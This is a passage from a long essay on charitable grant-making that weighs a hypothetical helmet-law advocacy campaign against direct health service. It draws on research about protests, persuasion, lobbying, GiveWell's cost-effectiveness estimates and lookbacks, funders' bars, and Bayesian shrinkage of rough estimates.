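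The one exception was the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Liberal views on racial issues rose by about four points nationally, and fewer people intended to vote for Donald Trump. Size can't explain this, since the 2017 Women's March drew more people and had no consistent effect on attitudes. In the 2024 text, Gethin and Pons said they could not rule out that Floyd's death and the news coverage, rather than the protests, had changed people's minds. The abstract of a revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, more firmly credits the protests with increasing both support for the Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues, and reports minimal effects for the other waves.

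The 2025 reviewer had excluded Black Lives Matter for a related reason. Klein Teeselink and Melios had used rain to estimate the protests' effect on the 2020 election, but their method also found effects in six of nine periods without the protests, when there could be none. The effect it found for a fortnight a month before the protests was nearly as large as its estimate for the protests themselves. So even for the movement with the clearest national change in opinion, it is hard to separate the effect of the protests from that of everything else that was happening.

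The Tea Party result and the null results could both be right. The later surveys were precise enough to show an effect on opinion as large as the one Madestam and colleagues found, so imprecision doesn't explain the difference, but timing may explain some of it. The Tea Party rallies launched a new movement, and the vote came a year and a half later, whereas Gethin and Pons mostly measured attitudes within weeks or months. Their design would also have missed the Earth Day effect, which appeared years later in people who had been at school in 1970. Nor can comparing counties detect the effect of a protest that changes minds everywhere through television. Still, a donor who is asked to fund a march should start from the results for the 14 waves, because the march is much more likely to be an ordinary one than the start of a movement like the Tea Party.

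Most of the evidence on violent protest points to harm. Wasow (2020) used rainfall to study the unrest of the 1960s and found that violent protests reduced the Democratic vote share among white voters by about 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.5. Gethin and Pons conclude that protests rarely provoke a backlash unless they become violent, though they list a study of the 1992 Los Angeles riot among those that found opinion moving in the protesters' favour. They also suggest, based on the success of Black Lives Matter, that transgressive protest achieves more than contained demonstrations. But they are generalising from one movement, and a protest can be transgressive without being violent.

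The case for peaceful protest depends on separating it from violent protest. When the 2025 reviewer pooled Wasow's result for violent protests with those for peaceful ones, the average effect was no longer clearly positive. The reviewer had sensible reasons for separating them, since laboratory experiments also find that people sympathise more with peaceful protesters, but the pool included only one violent case. The distinction is also harder for a funder to apply than for a researcher, because a funder can't be sure that a march it pays for will stay peaceful.

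### Persuading voters and consumers

Researchers can randomly assign leaflets, phone calls and doorstep conversations, which they can't do with protests. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine of their own, run with a national canvassing organisation. In the earlier experiments, contacting voters within two months of polling day in a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent interval –0.29 to 0.55), or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. Kalla and Broockman consider zero the best estimate, and their own experiments also averaged zero.

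These experiments rule out an older explanation for weak campaign effects, that the two sides cancel each other out. A rival campaign doesn't know which voters were chosen at random, so it can't aim its reply at them. Kalla and Broockman think party labels are the main obstacle. By the end of a general election, people have heard the arguments, and nearly all vote for the party they already prefer.

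Persuasion works better without party labels. In referendums on specific measures, the average effect was 3.23 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. The average for primaries, in which candidates of the same party compete, was higher at 4.51 points, but its interval includes zero. A vote on a helmet law might be more like a referendum than a general election, as long as the parties don't take opposite sides. However, 12 of the 23 referendum estimates come from a single study of mailings, which makes that average less reliable.

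Results also depend on when the effect is measured. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election, the effect averaged about 2 points if researchers measured it at once, but –0.6, which is indistinguishable from zero, if they waited. An evaluator who surveyed people a few days after a canvass could honestly report an effect that would disappear by polling day. But the same two researchers found large and lasting effects from doorstep conversations about LGBTQ rights, where canvassers were again discussing an issue and not a party's candidate.

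Kalla and Broockman also asked other researchers for unpublished work and heard of at least five more experiments with null results that nobody had written up. Including them would hardly change the conclusion, which was already null, but five missing null results could matter a great deal in a field where the published average is positive.

Animal advocates face a harder task than election campaigners because they want people to change what they eat every day. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) pooled 41 studies of 112 interventions, with about 87,000 participants. It included only randomised trials that measured what people actually ate at least a day after the intervention began. Some trials gave people arguments about animals, health or the environment. Others told them how popular vegetarian dishes were,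 or moved those dishes up the menu.

The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.12. If the number of meat dishes that people eat in a week has a standard deviation of four, the average participant gave up roughly one a month. Trials that targeted only red and processed meat had a larger effect, at 0.25 standard deviations, but nobody knows whether participants ate more chicken and fish instead. That switch would probably be worse for animal welfare than no change, because it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat.

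The researchers' summary, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, reports that the average effect nearly tripled, to 0.2, when they added 22 studies of the same kind of work that were slightly too weak to meet their standards. It also reports that rigorous evaluations by animal charities found a slight backlash on average. To their credit, the charities published these results, and several have since moved from leafleting to corporate campaigns and policy work.

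The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two experts to assess the meta-analysis. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praised its open data but objected that the researchers had mishandled missing data, excluded small studies unnecessarily, guessed at many effect sizes and failed to assess bias seriously. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* (2025) called the statistics strong but the literature search non-standard. These faults make the exact figure of 0.07 unreliable. They cast less doubt on the conclusion that effects are small, because small studies tend to report larger effects, and including them would probably have raised the average without making it more believable.

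An intervention with a small effect can still be worth funding. One reader of the summary cited a study whose intervention cost an estimated $14 or so per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, when many carbon offsets cost $100 or more. Green agreed that such work could be cost-effective but knew of no way to scale up the best example, in which a university replaced an ordinary economics lecture with one on meat. The same reasoning applies to protest. Gethin and Pons can rule out changes in opinion of more than one point, but a half-point change would be good value if the march was cheap and the vote was close.

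### Informing and lobbying officials

A campaign can also go directly to policymakers. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this in Brazil with 1,818 mayors attending a national convention. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen by lot, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained what the letters looked like and what trials had found about them, and the mayors left with a short written brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls to ask whether they were sending such letters.

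Among the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent were using reminders. A mayor's attendance at the session raised the chance that the municipality used them by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about 20 points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, so the invitation itself raised the chance by about four points. Tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, gave answers that implied the same effect.

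Unlike the trials of persuasion, this experiment measured an actual change in policy, and the researchers waited more than a year to measure it. But they chose a policy that was easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend almost nobody, and a mayor can introduce them without asking a legislature. Hjort and colleagues warn that officials may respond less to costly or controversial proposals, or to information from a less trusted source. They also can't tell whether the evidence persuaded the mayors or the mayors simply hadn't thought of sending letters, in which case a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

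In a companion experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials to predict the effect of a programme for young children and then offered them the results of real trials. On average, the officials were willing to give up something of value to see the results, and they changed their predictions accordingly, by more when the trial was large. About a quarter didn't change their predictions.

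These results make LEEP's account of Malawi more believable, since the Bureau of Standards there also had the power to act but lacked information. Information is less likely to help pass a helmet law, because most legislators already know that helmets save lives. If they haven't passed one, the reason is more likely to be cost, indifference or fear of annoying riders, and a briefing can't do much about those.

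Lobbyists also need access to lawmakers. In 2014 Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, an American progressive group, on a field experiment in which lawmakers were far more likely to meet campaign donors than ordinary constituents, according to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*. The experiment is good evidence about access, but a legislator who agrees to a meeting may still vote against the bill. The result also gives some support to Lechterman's worry about wealthy donors. If money buys meetings in the helmet donor's country too, lawmakers may hear from the campaign but not from the riders who would pay the fines.

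### Grading the evidence for a proposed campaign

A donor can grade the evidence for a campaign in an afternoon. The donor first writes out the chain of events from the grant to the final benefit and lists each study next to the link it tests. Any link without a study is a guess, and the donor should label it as one. This helps prevent the common mistake of trusting the whole chain because one link has an excellent study.

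Next the donor should ask how similar the studied case is to the proposed one in the respects that probably produced the effect. Kalla and Broockman found that similar tactics in the same country moved 3 per cent of voters in referendums and almost nobody in general elections, so the presence of party labels may matter more than the country. For work with officials, the cost of the policy, the strength of the opposition and the official's power to act alone probably matter more than whether both countries are poor.

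Finally, the donor should ask whether anyone would have heard about the study if it had found nothing. Null results are more likely to become public when researchers register the study in advance, when they cover every case instead of choosing a famous one, or when an organisation publishes findings that hurt its own interests. If the only evidence is a handful of successes that campaigners collected, the donor should assume that there were failures too.

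Applied to the helmet campaign, the procedure gives these results:

| Evidence | Link it tests | Similarity to the helmet campaign | Would a null result have come out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madestam and colleagues on the Tea Party | From rallies to votes and legislators' behaviour | Low: a mass partisan movement | Doubtful |
| Gethin and Pons on 14 protest waves | From protests to attention, opinions and votes | Low to moderate: ordinary protests, but in a polarised country | Yes, most of the results were null |
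| Kalla and Broockman on referendums | From contact with voters to their votes on an issue | Moderate: no party labels, but voters decide directly | Partly: they asked for unpublished work |
| Green and colleagues on meat | From persuasion to daily habits | Moderate for voluntary helmet use, low for a law with fines | Mostly: 95 of the 112 results were null |
| Hjort and colleagues on mayors | From a briefing to a new policy | Moderate: a real policy, but cheap and uncontroversial | Uncertain |

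None of these studies tests whether a campaign can get a contested bill through a legislature years early, which is what the donor's 20 per cent estimates. The study of mayors is the closest match, but its 10-point effect came from a much easier request. The 20 per cent is therefore mostly judgement, and the donor should treat it as weakly supported when correcting the estimate of 500 deaths. The evidence is more useful for deciding how to spend the $1 million. It favours lobbying and briefing legislators over a march, and keeping the parties from taking sides. It also favours a law over advertisements that ask riders to wear helmets, since the meat trials suggest that giving people good reasons to change a daily habit has little effect.

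## Comparing a rough estimate with a well-tested one

The helmet donor is comparing an estimated 500 deaths prevented by the campaign with 200 prevented by direct service. The donor will have to lower the 500. But the 200 is also an estimate, and the donor should know how reliable it is before using it as the standard.

### How certain direct service is

GiveWell gives two costs for each of its Top Charities. For bed nets, *Our Top Charities* puts them at about $6 to provide a net and about $5,500 to save a life. The $6 is close to certain, because GiveWell calculates it from the charity's spending and the number of nets delivered, and surveyors later visit a sample of homes to look for the nets. The $5,500 comes from a model. It implies that about 900 nets prevent one death, which can't be traced to a particular net.

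GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with vaccination payments and $5,500 with nets. These are averages for 2022 to 2024, which GiveWell rounds up to the nearest $500 because it doesn't think its models can detect smaller differences. Costs also vary by place. For two malaria medicine grants in March 2024, GiveWell estimated $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

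In 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant ever, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the money will supply 92 million nets, half of which nobody else would have supplied, and prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. The estimate depends on how often young children die of malaria, how much nets reduce that risk, and how long the nets last before they tear. From a review of studies in several countries, GiveWell estimated that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying of malaria by 24 to 56 per cent, depending on the location.

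The number of malaria deaths is harder to estimate, because researchers model it from very little data. GiveWell estimates that malaria is involved in 56 per cent of child deaths in the areas concerned. A study of tissue samples in Sierra Leone, where conditions are similar, found malaria in about 43 per cent. If the Congolese share were also 43 per cent, the grant would prevent roughly a quarter fewer deaths.

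GiveWell has also tried to check its model against actual deaths. Congolese provinces hand out nets at different times, so its researchers could compare children by how long they had been protected. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* reports that net campaigns cut the risk of death by around a quarter, about what GiveWell had assumed. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and plans to submit it for peer review.

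### What GiveWell's reviews of past grants found

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it now thinks happened. Two of the five below come from its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), and its staff discussed the other three in a webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026).

| Grant | Expected | Later estimate | Main reason for the change |
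|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination payments, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths prevented | 7,900 | Cost per child was half what GiveWell expected |
| Vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths prevented | 450 | Less deficiency, and more children got supplements anyway |
| Chlorine dispensers, Uganda and Malawi | 5 million users | 2 million | The charity's surveys overstated use |
| Bed nets, Congo | Child deaths down by about 25% | About the same | |
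| Antibiotic supply, Tanzania | Cost-effective enough to fund | About as expected | |

GiveWell's review of the vaccination payments also contained an error, which led staff to understate the programme's effect. They found it twelve days after publishing the review. Correcting it raised the estimate of deaths prevented by all $120 million that GiveWell had given from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

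The chlorine dispensers are the most worrying case, because the early data looked so good. Evidence Action, the charity that runs the programme, installed about 24,000 new dispensers as planned. Its own surveys put the share of people using them at 56 per cent, against a forecast of 55. By September 2025, when it published its *Lookback* on the grant, GiveWell had seen conflicting data from Kenya and cut its estimate of users by about 20 per cent. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* reports that an independent survey then found 2 million users in Uganda and Malawi, not the 5 million GiveWell had expected. The charity's surveyors had judged chlorine levels by matching the colour of the water to a wheel, so their hopes could have influenced their readings. GiveWell did not renew the grant. In *Following the evidence even when it’s hard*, Evidence Action now expects only about 470,000 of the 1.8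 million people within reach of its remaining Ugandan dispensers to use them.

The Tanzanian grant is the closest of the five to advocacy. It paid Results for Development to help the government keep health facilities stocked with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. The share of facilities that had it rose from about 50 per cent in 2017 to 90 per cent in 2022. But the government had wanted to increase the supply anyway, so GiveWell looked at medicines the grant didn't cover, such as paracetamol. Their supply rose too, though more slowly, which suggests the grant made some difference. Adam Salisbury, who reviewed the grant, said confident conclusions about such grants can still be very hard to reach.

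Errors of this size mean the helmet donor's figure of 200 deaths could easily be 100 or 400. Five reviews are too few to show whether GiveWell is too optimistic on average, and most of them replace old inputs with better ones without counting any deaths. Still, direct service has an advantage, because GiveWell could send somebody to find out how many people used the dispensers, whereas the helmet donor can never observe what the legislature would have done without the campaign.

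*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) provides the best direct comparison of the two kinds of estimate. Researchers at Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each valued a sample of the other's grants. On GiveWell's grants, mostly for direct service, Coefficient Giving's figures were on average only 1.11 times GiveWell's. On Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of them for policy and research, its figures were roughly three times GiveWell's. In 2022, when different researchers looked at different grants, the ratio for such grants was only 1.27, so the threefold figure is rough. Both teams could still be wrong about direct service, since they use similar methods and much of the same evidence. But if their estimates for the same grants differ threefold, at least one team is off by a factor of 1.7 or more.

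### The funder's bar

A funder with many options needs a single standard for comparing them. Funders call this the bar, meaning the minimum amount of good per dollar they will accept. It depends on the best other use of the money.

Coefficient Giving measures good in dollars to an average American. It set its first bar in 2015 by asking how much more a dollar is worth to someone very poor. Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, which it published in 2019 as Open Philanthropy, explains the calculation. People who received cash from GiveDirectly lived on about $290 a year, and the average American on about $34,000. Coefficient Giving assumes that doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, however much they had before. For $34,000 a donor could double one American's income for a year. After overheads of about 10 per cent, the same money could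 double the incomes of about 106 GiveDirectly recipients:

$34,000 × 0.9 ÷ $290 ≈ 106

A dollar given to the very poor therefore counts for roughly 100 times as much as a dollar of extra income for an American. A campaign to raise American incomes had to raise them by at least $100 for every dollar spent to do as much good as a donation to GiveDirectly.

By the end of 2018 GiveWell had seven charities that it considered about 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and they could use another $290 million. On Open Philanthropy's scale, where cash scores 100x, that money could achieve 500x to 1,500x, so in 2019 Open Philanthropy concluded that its bar for funding should be nearer 1,000x than 100x. By 2023 the bar was slightly over 2,000x. Berger and Oehlsen, who worked there, said it had risen because the organisation's assets had fallen by about a third, more of the money was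 likely to go to preventing global catastrophes, and staff had found better things to fund.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving cut its bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving did so mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and other donors. It would rather save lives now, while that is still relatively cheap, than wait until more donors are competing for the same opportunities. It also thinks that advanced AI could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid later. GiveWell lowered its bar in 2026 too, from 8 to 6 times the value of cash.

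For a health programme, 1,000x means gaining a year of healthy life for $100. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for new funds translates this into deaths: $100 million should prevent the equivalent of about 20,000 deaths of children under five, or one for every $5,000. That happens to be the cost of the helmet donor's direct service. At 2,000x, a funder would want a death prevented for every $2,500, or 400 for the donor's $1 million. (A young child loses more years of life than an adult motorcyclist, but the helmet example counts all deaths equally.)

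### Open Philanthropy's 2019 review

Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants in 2019, partly to see which of its own grants would meet it. Since 2015 it had made about 300 grants, totaling almost $200 million, for scientific research and for American policy on criminal justice, immigration, housing and the economy. Staff reviewed the largest and found 33, totaling $73 million, whose value someone had roughly estimated beforehand.

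All 33 estimates were at least 100x, which isn't very informative because 100x was the bar when staff were choosing what to fund. Only eight grants, worth about $32 million, reached 1,000x. More than half of that money went to Target Malaria, a research project on genetically modified mosquitoes, rather than to advocacy.

Open Philanthropy thought even these estimates were probably too high. Programme officers had estimated the value of their own grants, usually after deciding they liked them. They had accepted controversial claims at face value, including the stated chance that a grant would change a policy. Many had not allowed for delay or for the possibility that the research behind a policy was wrong.

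Many had also left out diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra dollar to achieve less than the one before. This matters more for advocacy than for bed nets. Berger and Oehlsen expect returns to advocacy to be roughly logarithmic, so raising a campaign's budget from $1 million to $2 million does about as much good as raising it from $2 million to $4 million. If the helmet campaign already had $3 million, the donor's extra $1 million would add less than the campaign's average results suggest.

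Open Philanthropy nevertheless decided to carry on. One argument was that many people think extra income matters more to the better-off than its formula assumes, or that donors owe more to their fellow citizens, and the American grants look better on either view. Open Philanthropy was also pursuing what it calls hits-based giving, in which a few great successes make up for many failures, and it expected to learn from the grants whether or not they succeeded. Weighted by size, the 33 estimates averaged slightly more than 1,000x.

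That average is less reassuring than it sounds, because it comes from the same estimates that Open Philanthropy had just called too optimistic. If those estimates were double the true values, the true average would be only a little above 500x. Open Philanthropy admitted that better calculations would more likely than not make the grants look worse, although a campaign that pushed a policy past a tipping point could turn out better than anyone had estimated.

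The review is weak evidence about the helmet campaign, because none of the policy grants was for a law in a poor country. Open Philanthropy suspected it had been looking in the wrong place. It still expected some advocacy or research to beat GiveWell's charities, especially work aimed at the global poor. It later set up programmes on lead exposure, air pollution in South Asia and foreign aid policy, and in 2025 it wrote that opportunities of this kind were one reason its bar had not fallen further. But it estimated their value itself, and GiveWell's researchers would probably have given lower figures.

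### The optimizer's curse

A donor who picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten campaigns would each prevent 100 deaths, and a donor estimates each one separately. The errors average zero with a standard deviation of 300, so about a third of the estimates are off by more than 300 deaths. The highest of the ten will be about 560 on average, so the donor who funds that campaign will expect to prevent about 560 deaths but will prevent 100.

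The helmet donor's estimate of 500 is below 560. If the donor looked at ten campaigns before choosing this one, error alone could easily have produced an estimate that high.

The problem is worse when some estimates are rougher than others, because the roughest produce the most extreme numbers. A donor who ranks campaigns and health programmes in one list will tend to find campaigns at the top, whether or not they are better. Avoiding arithmetic doesn't help because, as Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out, a donor who thinks informally is still comparing uncertain options and choosing the one that seems best.

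### Correcting the helmet-law estimate

Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, set out a remedy in its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He starts by noting that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate gets this result by adding ten imaginary reviews, each with the site's average score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. By that method, three five-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

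The average score is a prior, meaning what one would expect of a beer before reading any reviews of it. Moving an estimate towards the prior is called shrinkage, and a rough estimate should move further than a reliable one. A campaign has no reviews to count, so Karnofsky uses standard deviations to measure how much campaigns differ and how far off the estimate might be. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the correction is:

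weight = (spread of the prior)² ÷ [(spread of the prior)² + (error of the estimate)²]

corrected estimate = prior mean + weight × (estimate − prior mean)

Suppose the helmet donor thinks that $1 million campaigns of this kind prevent 100 deaths on average, with a standard deviation of 200. The average is half what direct service achieves, because most campaigns fail. The donor's own estimate is 500, with an error of 300, because the 20 per cent chance of success is mostly judgement. Then:

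weight = 200² ÷ (200² + 300²) = 0.31

corrected estimate = 100 + 0.31 × (500 − 100) ≈ 223 deaths prevented

The following sections round this to 225. Both 500 and 225 are expected values. The campaign will prevent 2,500 deaths if it makes the difference, and none otherwise.

If the campaign prevents 225 deaths, it costs about $4,400 per death prevented, compared with $5,000 for direct service. It would pass Coefficient Giving's bar today, but it would have failed in early 2026, when $1 million had to prevent about 400 deaths. Its lead of 25 deaths over direct service is also small compared with the corrected estimate's standard deviation of about 166. Even if direct service were certain to prevent 200 deaths, the chance that the campaign is the better choice would be only about 55 per cent. The donor shrinks only the campaign's estimate, because GiveWell already marks down its own evidence,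 for instance when a trial took place somewhere else.

The result depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior mean | Spread of the prior | Weight on the estimate | Corrected estimate | Better than direct service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.31 | 223 | Yes |
| 50 | 200 | 0.31 | 188 | No |
| 200 | 200 | 0.31 | 292 | Yes |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 140 | No |
| 100 | 300 | 0.50 | 300 | Yes |

With the other numbers fixed, direct service is better if the prior mean is below about 67 or the error of the estimate is above about 346. A donor can't know either number that precisely, so the calculation can't show which option is better, but it does show that the campaign is roughly as good as direct service rather than two and a half times better.

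Karnofsky's formula can also be applied to extravagant claims. Suppose the campaigners had promised to prevent 5,000 deaths instead of 500, and the error were also ten times larger. The corrected estimate would be about 122, lower than before, because the donor can learn almost nothing from such a rough claim. Cutting the claim by 90 per cent instead would leave it at 500. Karnofsky objects to such arbitrary discounts because they don't depend on how weak the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior.

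### Objections to shrinkage

The most obvious objection is that the prior is a guess, and Karnofsky concedes much of this. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of its beers, but nobody knows how much good charities do per dollar on average, or which charities to include in that average. A deworming charity could be grouped with other deworming charities, with all health charities, or with everything people do to help others. Even BeerAdvocate had no formal reason for adding ten reviews rather than 100. Karnofsky believed that it had once added more, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number.

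In a comment on Karnofsky's article, a reader, David Barry, calculated how much the choice could matter. He took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5 per cent. A typical charity in the field would then save a life for about $4,500 if charities differed ten-thousandfold in what they achieved per dollar, leaving out the extremes, but for about $260 if they differed only tenfold. Two donors who accepted the same estimate could therefore disagree about seventeenfold on the cost to expect, solely because they made different assumptions about how much charities vary.

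Karnofsky answers that leaving out the prior is worse. Taking a rough estimate literally means treating a wildly good result as no less plausible than an ordinary one, which contradicts experience. His own prior was sceptical, because the more GiveWell looked into an estimate, the more unjustified optimism it found. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* describes how its staff soon afterwards found serious faults in a leading set of published figures on what aid programmes achieve per dollar.

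He is right that some prior is unavoidable, but his advice on choosing one is less satisfying. He thought a formal prior would usually leave out most of what an experienced person knows, and preferred to state his intuition openly and let others argue with it. But an intuition is harder to check than a formula. A donor who dislikes politics could settle on a low prior for advocacy and never discover that it was wrong.

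For the 2019 review, Open Philanthropy looked at five published lists of social and health programmes. In each, a programme one standard deviation better than average was 5 to 10 times as cost-effective, though errors in the estimates probably exaggerated the differences. Open Philanthropy concluded that a health programme could believably be 10 times as good as cash, but that claims of 100 or 1,000 times called for more scepticism. Nobody has a comparable list for campaigns in poor countries. The donor's prior mean of 100 is therefore a guess informed by the high failure rate of campaigns, and the table of alternatives deserves as much attention as the 223.

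Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, agreed with Karnofsky that estimates need adjusting but objected to the bell curve. Some programmes do harm, and a few are so good that a bell curve would almost rule them out. The helmet donor's prior, for example, puts the chance of a campaign preventing 1,000 deaths at about one in 300,000, which is hard to believe after the long American fight against smoking. A prior that gave outstanding campaigns a higher probability would shrink very high estimates less, but the donor would need to know how common such campaigns are, and nobody has measured that.

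Ord added that donors can accept all this and still maximise expected value, because shrinking an estimate is only a more careful way of calculating that value.

Evaluators of direct service have the same problem on a smaller scale. GiveWell estimated from direct evidence that chlorinating water in Kenya reduces child deaths by 6.1 per cent, then capped the figure at 5.6 per cent because a larger effect seemed implausible. *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) proposes weighting the evidence by its reliability instead. In that analysis, the direct evidence suggested a reduction of about 8 per cent and the indirect evidence 3.5 per cent. The direct figure was less certain and received a quarter of the weight, so the combined estimate was 4.6 per cent, compared with 5.75 per cent from a simple average.

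### What nobody has estimated

Shrinkage favours whatever has been studied most, and researchers mostly study what is easy to measure. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has debated the 2019 review with other effective altruists, used this to argue against relying on the review. He asked readers to imagine two worlds. In one, GiveWell's charities are the best way to help people alive today. In the other, some political campaigns are far better, and their supporters have published strong arguments for them, but the benefits are too hard to quantify for effective altruists to notice. GiveWell would recommend the same charities in both worlds. Ngo thought that Open Philanthropy's rough calculations would also come out much the same, because they missed most of what the best campaigns achieve. If so, the review can't be used to work out which world we live in.

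A donor on the other side of the debate replied that he had to choose something specific to fund. He expected to learn within 20 years that one of the alternatives he had considered was better than GiveWell's charities, but he didn't know which, and picking one almost at random still seemed like a bad bet. When he asked supporters of political campaigns what they thought a dollar could achieve, their answers were usually between 10 and 100 times its value, well short of 1,000x. He added that most people who campaign aren't trying to do the most good per dollar regardless of who benefits or where, so it would be surprising if they had found the best way to do it.

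Ngo is right that a shortage of estimates is not evidence against advocacy, and the reply about what campaigners say relies on one donor's conversations. But the reply about having to choose is hard to answer, because a donor can't fund a campaign that would beat bed nets without finding it first. The objection applies better to funders with research staff, who can look for the arguments Ngo describes, than to someone with $1 million and one proposal to consider. The helmet donor can at least ask people who know the country's politics why they think the campaign will work, and treat a good answer as evidence even if it contains no numbers.

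### One long calculation or several weak arguments

The estimate of 500 deaths comes from multiplying several numbers together, so if one is badly wrong, the result is too. If the campaign has no real chance of success, it doesn't matter how well the donor has estimated compliance. Karnofsky later called this style of reasoning "sequence thinking". He contrasted it with "cluster thinking", in which a person looks at a question from several angles and limits the influence of each according to how reliable it is. This prevents an enormous number from one unreliable calculation from outweighing everything else.

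Karnofsky had already given the statistical reason in 2011. When several estimates agree and their errors are largely unrelated, their average is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose the helmet donor gets a second estimate, also 500 with an error of 300, from the records of similar bills in neighbouring countries. If the two errors are unrelated, the error of the average falls to about 212 and the corrected estimate rises from 223 to about 288. If the second estimate relies on the same guess about the legislature, it adds no new information and the donor should stay at 223.

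GiveWell increasingly works this way, even for health programmes. Staff recently considered a vaccination programme in an area where modelled deaths from preventable diseases were high. On the models alone, the programme looked good. But recent data showed that most children there were already vaccinated, and staff found no major problem with the quality of the vaccinations. So many deaths were very unlikely with that level of vaccination, so staff concluded that the models probably overstated the deaths and turned the programme down.

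A weakness of cluster thinking is that a donor can keep collecting arguments until they support the conclusion he or she wanted. Five campaigners who say the helmet bill will pass may also have all heard it from the same legislator. A long calculation at least shows where the numbers came from, so a critic can challenge the 20 per cent directly. The donor can use both methods by keeping the calculation, writing down which answers would change the decision, and then asking people with no stake in the campaign whether the figure of 225 deaths is believable.

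## Accounting for knock-on effects

The corrected estimate of 225 deaths prevented leaves out the campaign's knock-on effects. The campaign's lead over direct service is 25 deaths prevented, so even a modest harmful effect could reverse the ranking. Researchers have measured a few of the knock-on effects of campaigns, but much of what people say about the rest is conjecture.

### Backlash and radical groups

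A campaign causes a backlash if it turns people or governments against its aim. One mechanism is reactance, which Faunalytics' *Moderate Vs. Radical Messaging In NGOs* describes as people doing more of something because they feel judged for it or restricted in their choices.

Critics often accused Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and disrupted sporting events from 2022 to 2025, of backfiring. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) split the accusation into four questions: whether the group turned the public against the policy it wanted, turned the public against climate activism, made the policy itself worse, or brought about more repression of protest. They concluded from surveys and press coverage that it had not turned the public or policymakers against Net Zero, Britain's plan to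 cut greenhouse gas emissions. Its effects on support for climate activism and on repression were less clear. The press was hostile, and the Daily Mail used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on the group.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment that fits this. Extreme protests left participants more concerned about climate change than moderate ones did, and only the activists lost support. So backlash against a cause may be rarer than critics think, at least for climate change. None of these studies measures the risk that worries the helmet donor, which is that riders will organise against the bill and legislators will vote it down and refuse to take it up again for years.

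A radical group can also change how people see the moderate groups in its movement, which researchers call a radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a group that used either peaceful or radical tactics, then all read the same description of a moderate group. In the animal-rights experiment, the radicals blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood. In both experiments, participants who had read about radical tactics supported the moderates slightly more, by about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal-rights experiment, however, the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that showing the two descriptions back to back, which encourages comparison,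 may have made a positive result more likely.

There is also some evidence from a real protest. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support* reports a survey of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blockaded the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the research in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. However, a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time and may have contributed to the rise. People who follow the news closely would also have heard more about both the blockade and climate change, which could explain the link with awareness. Greater awareness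 of Just Stop Oil wasn't associated with greater support for climate policies, which is what a funder would ultimately want.

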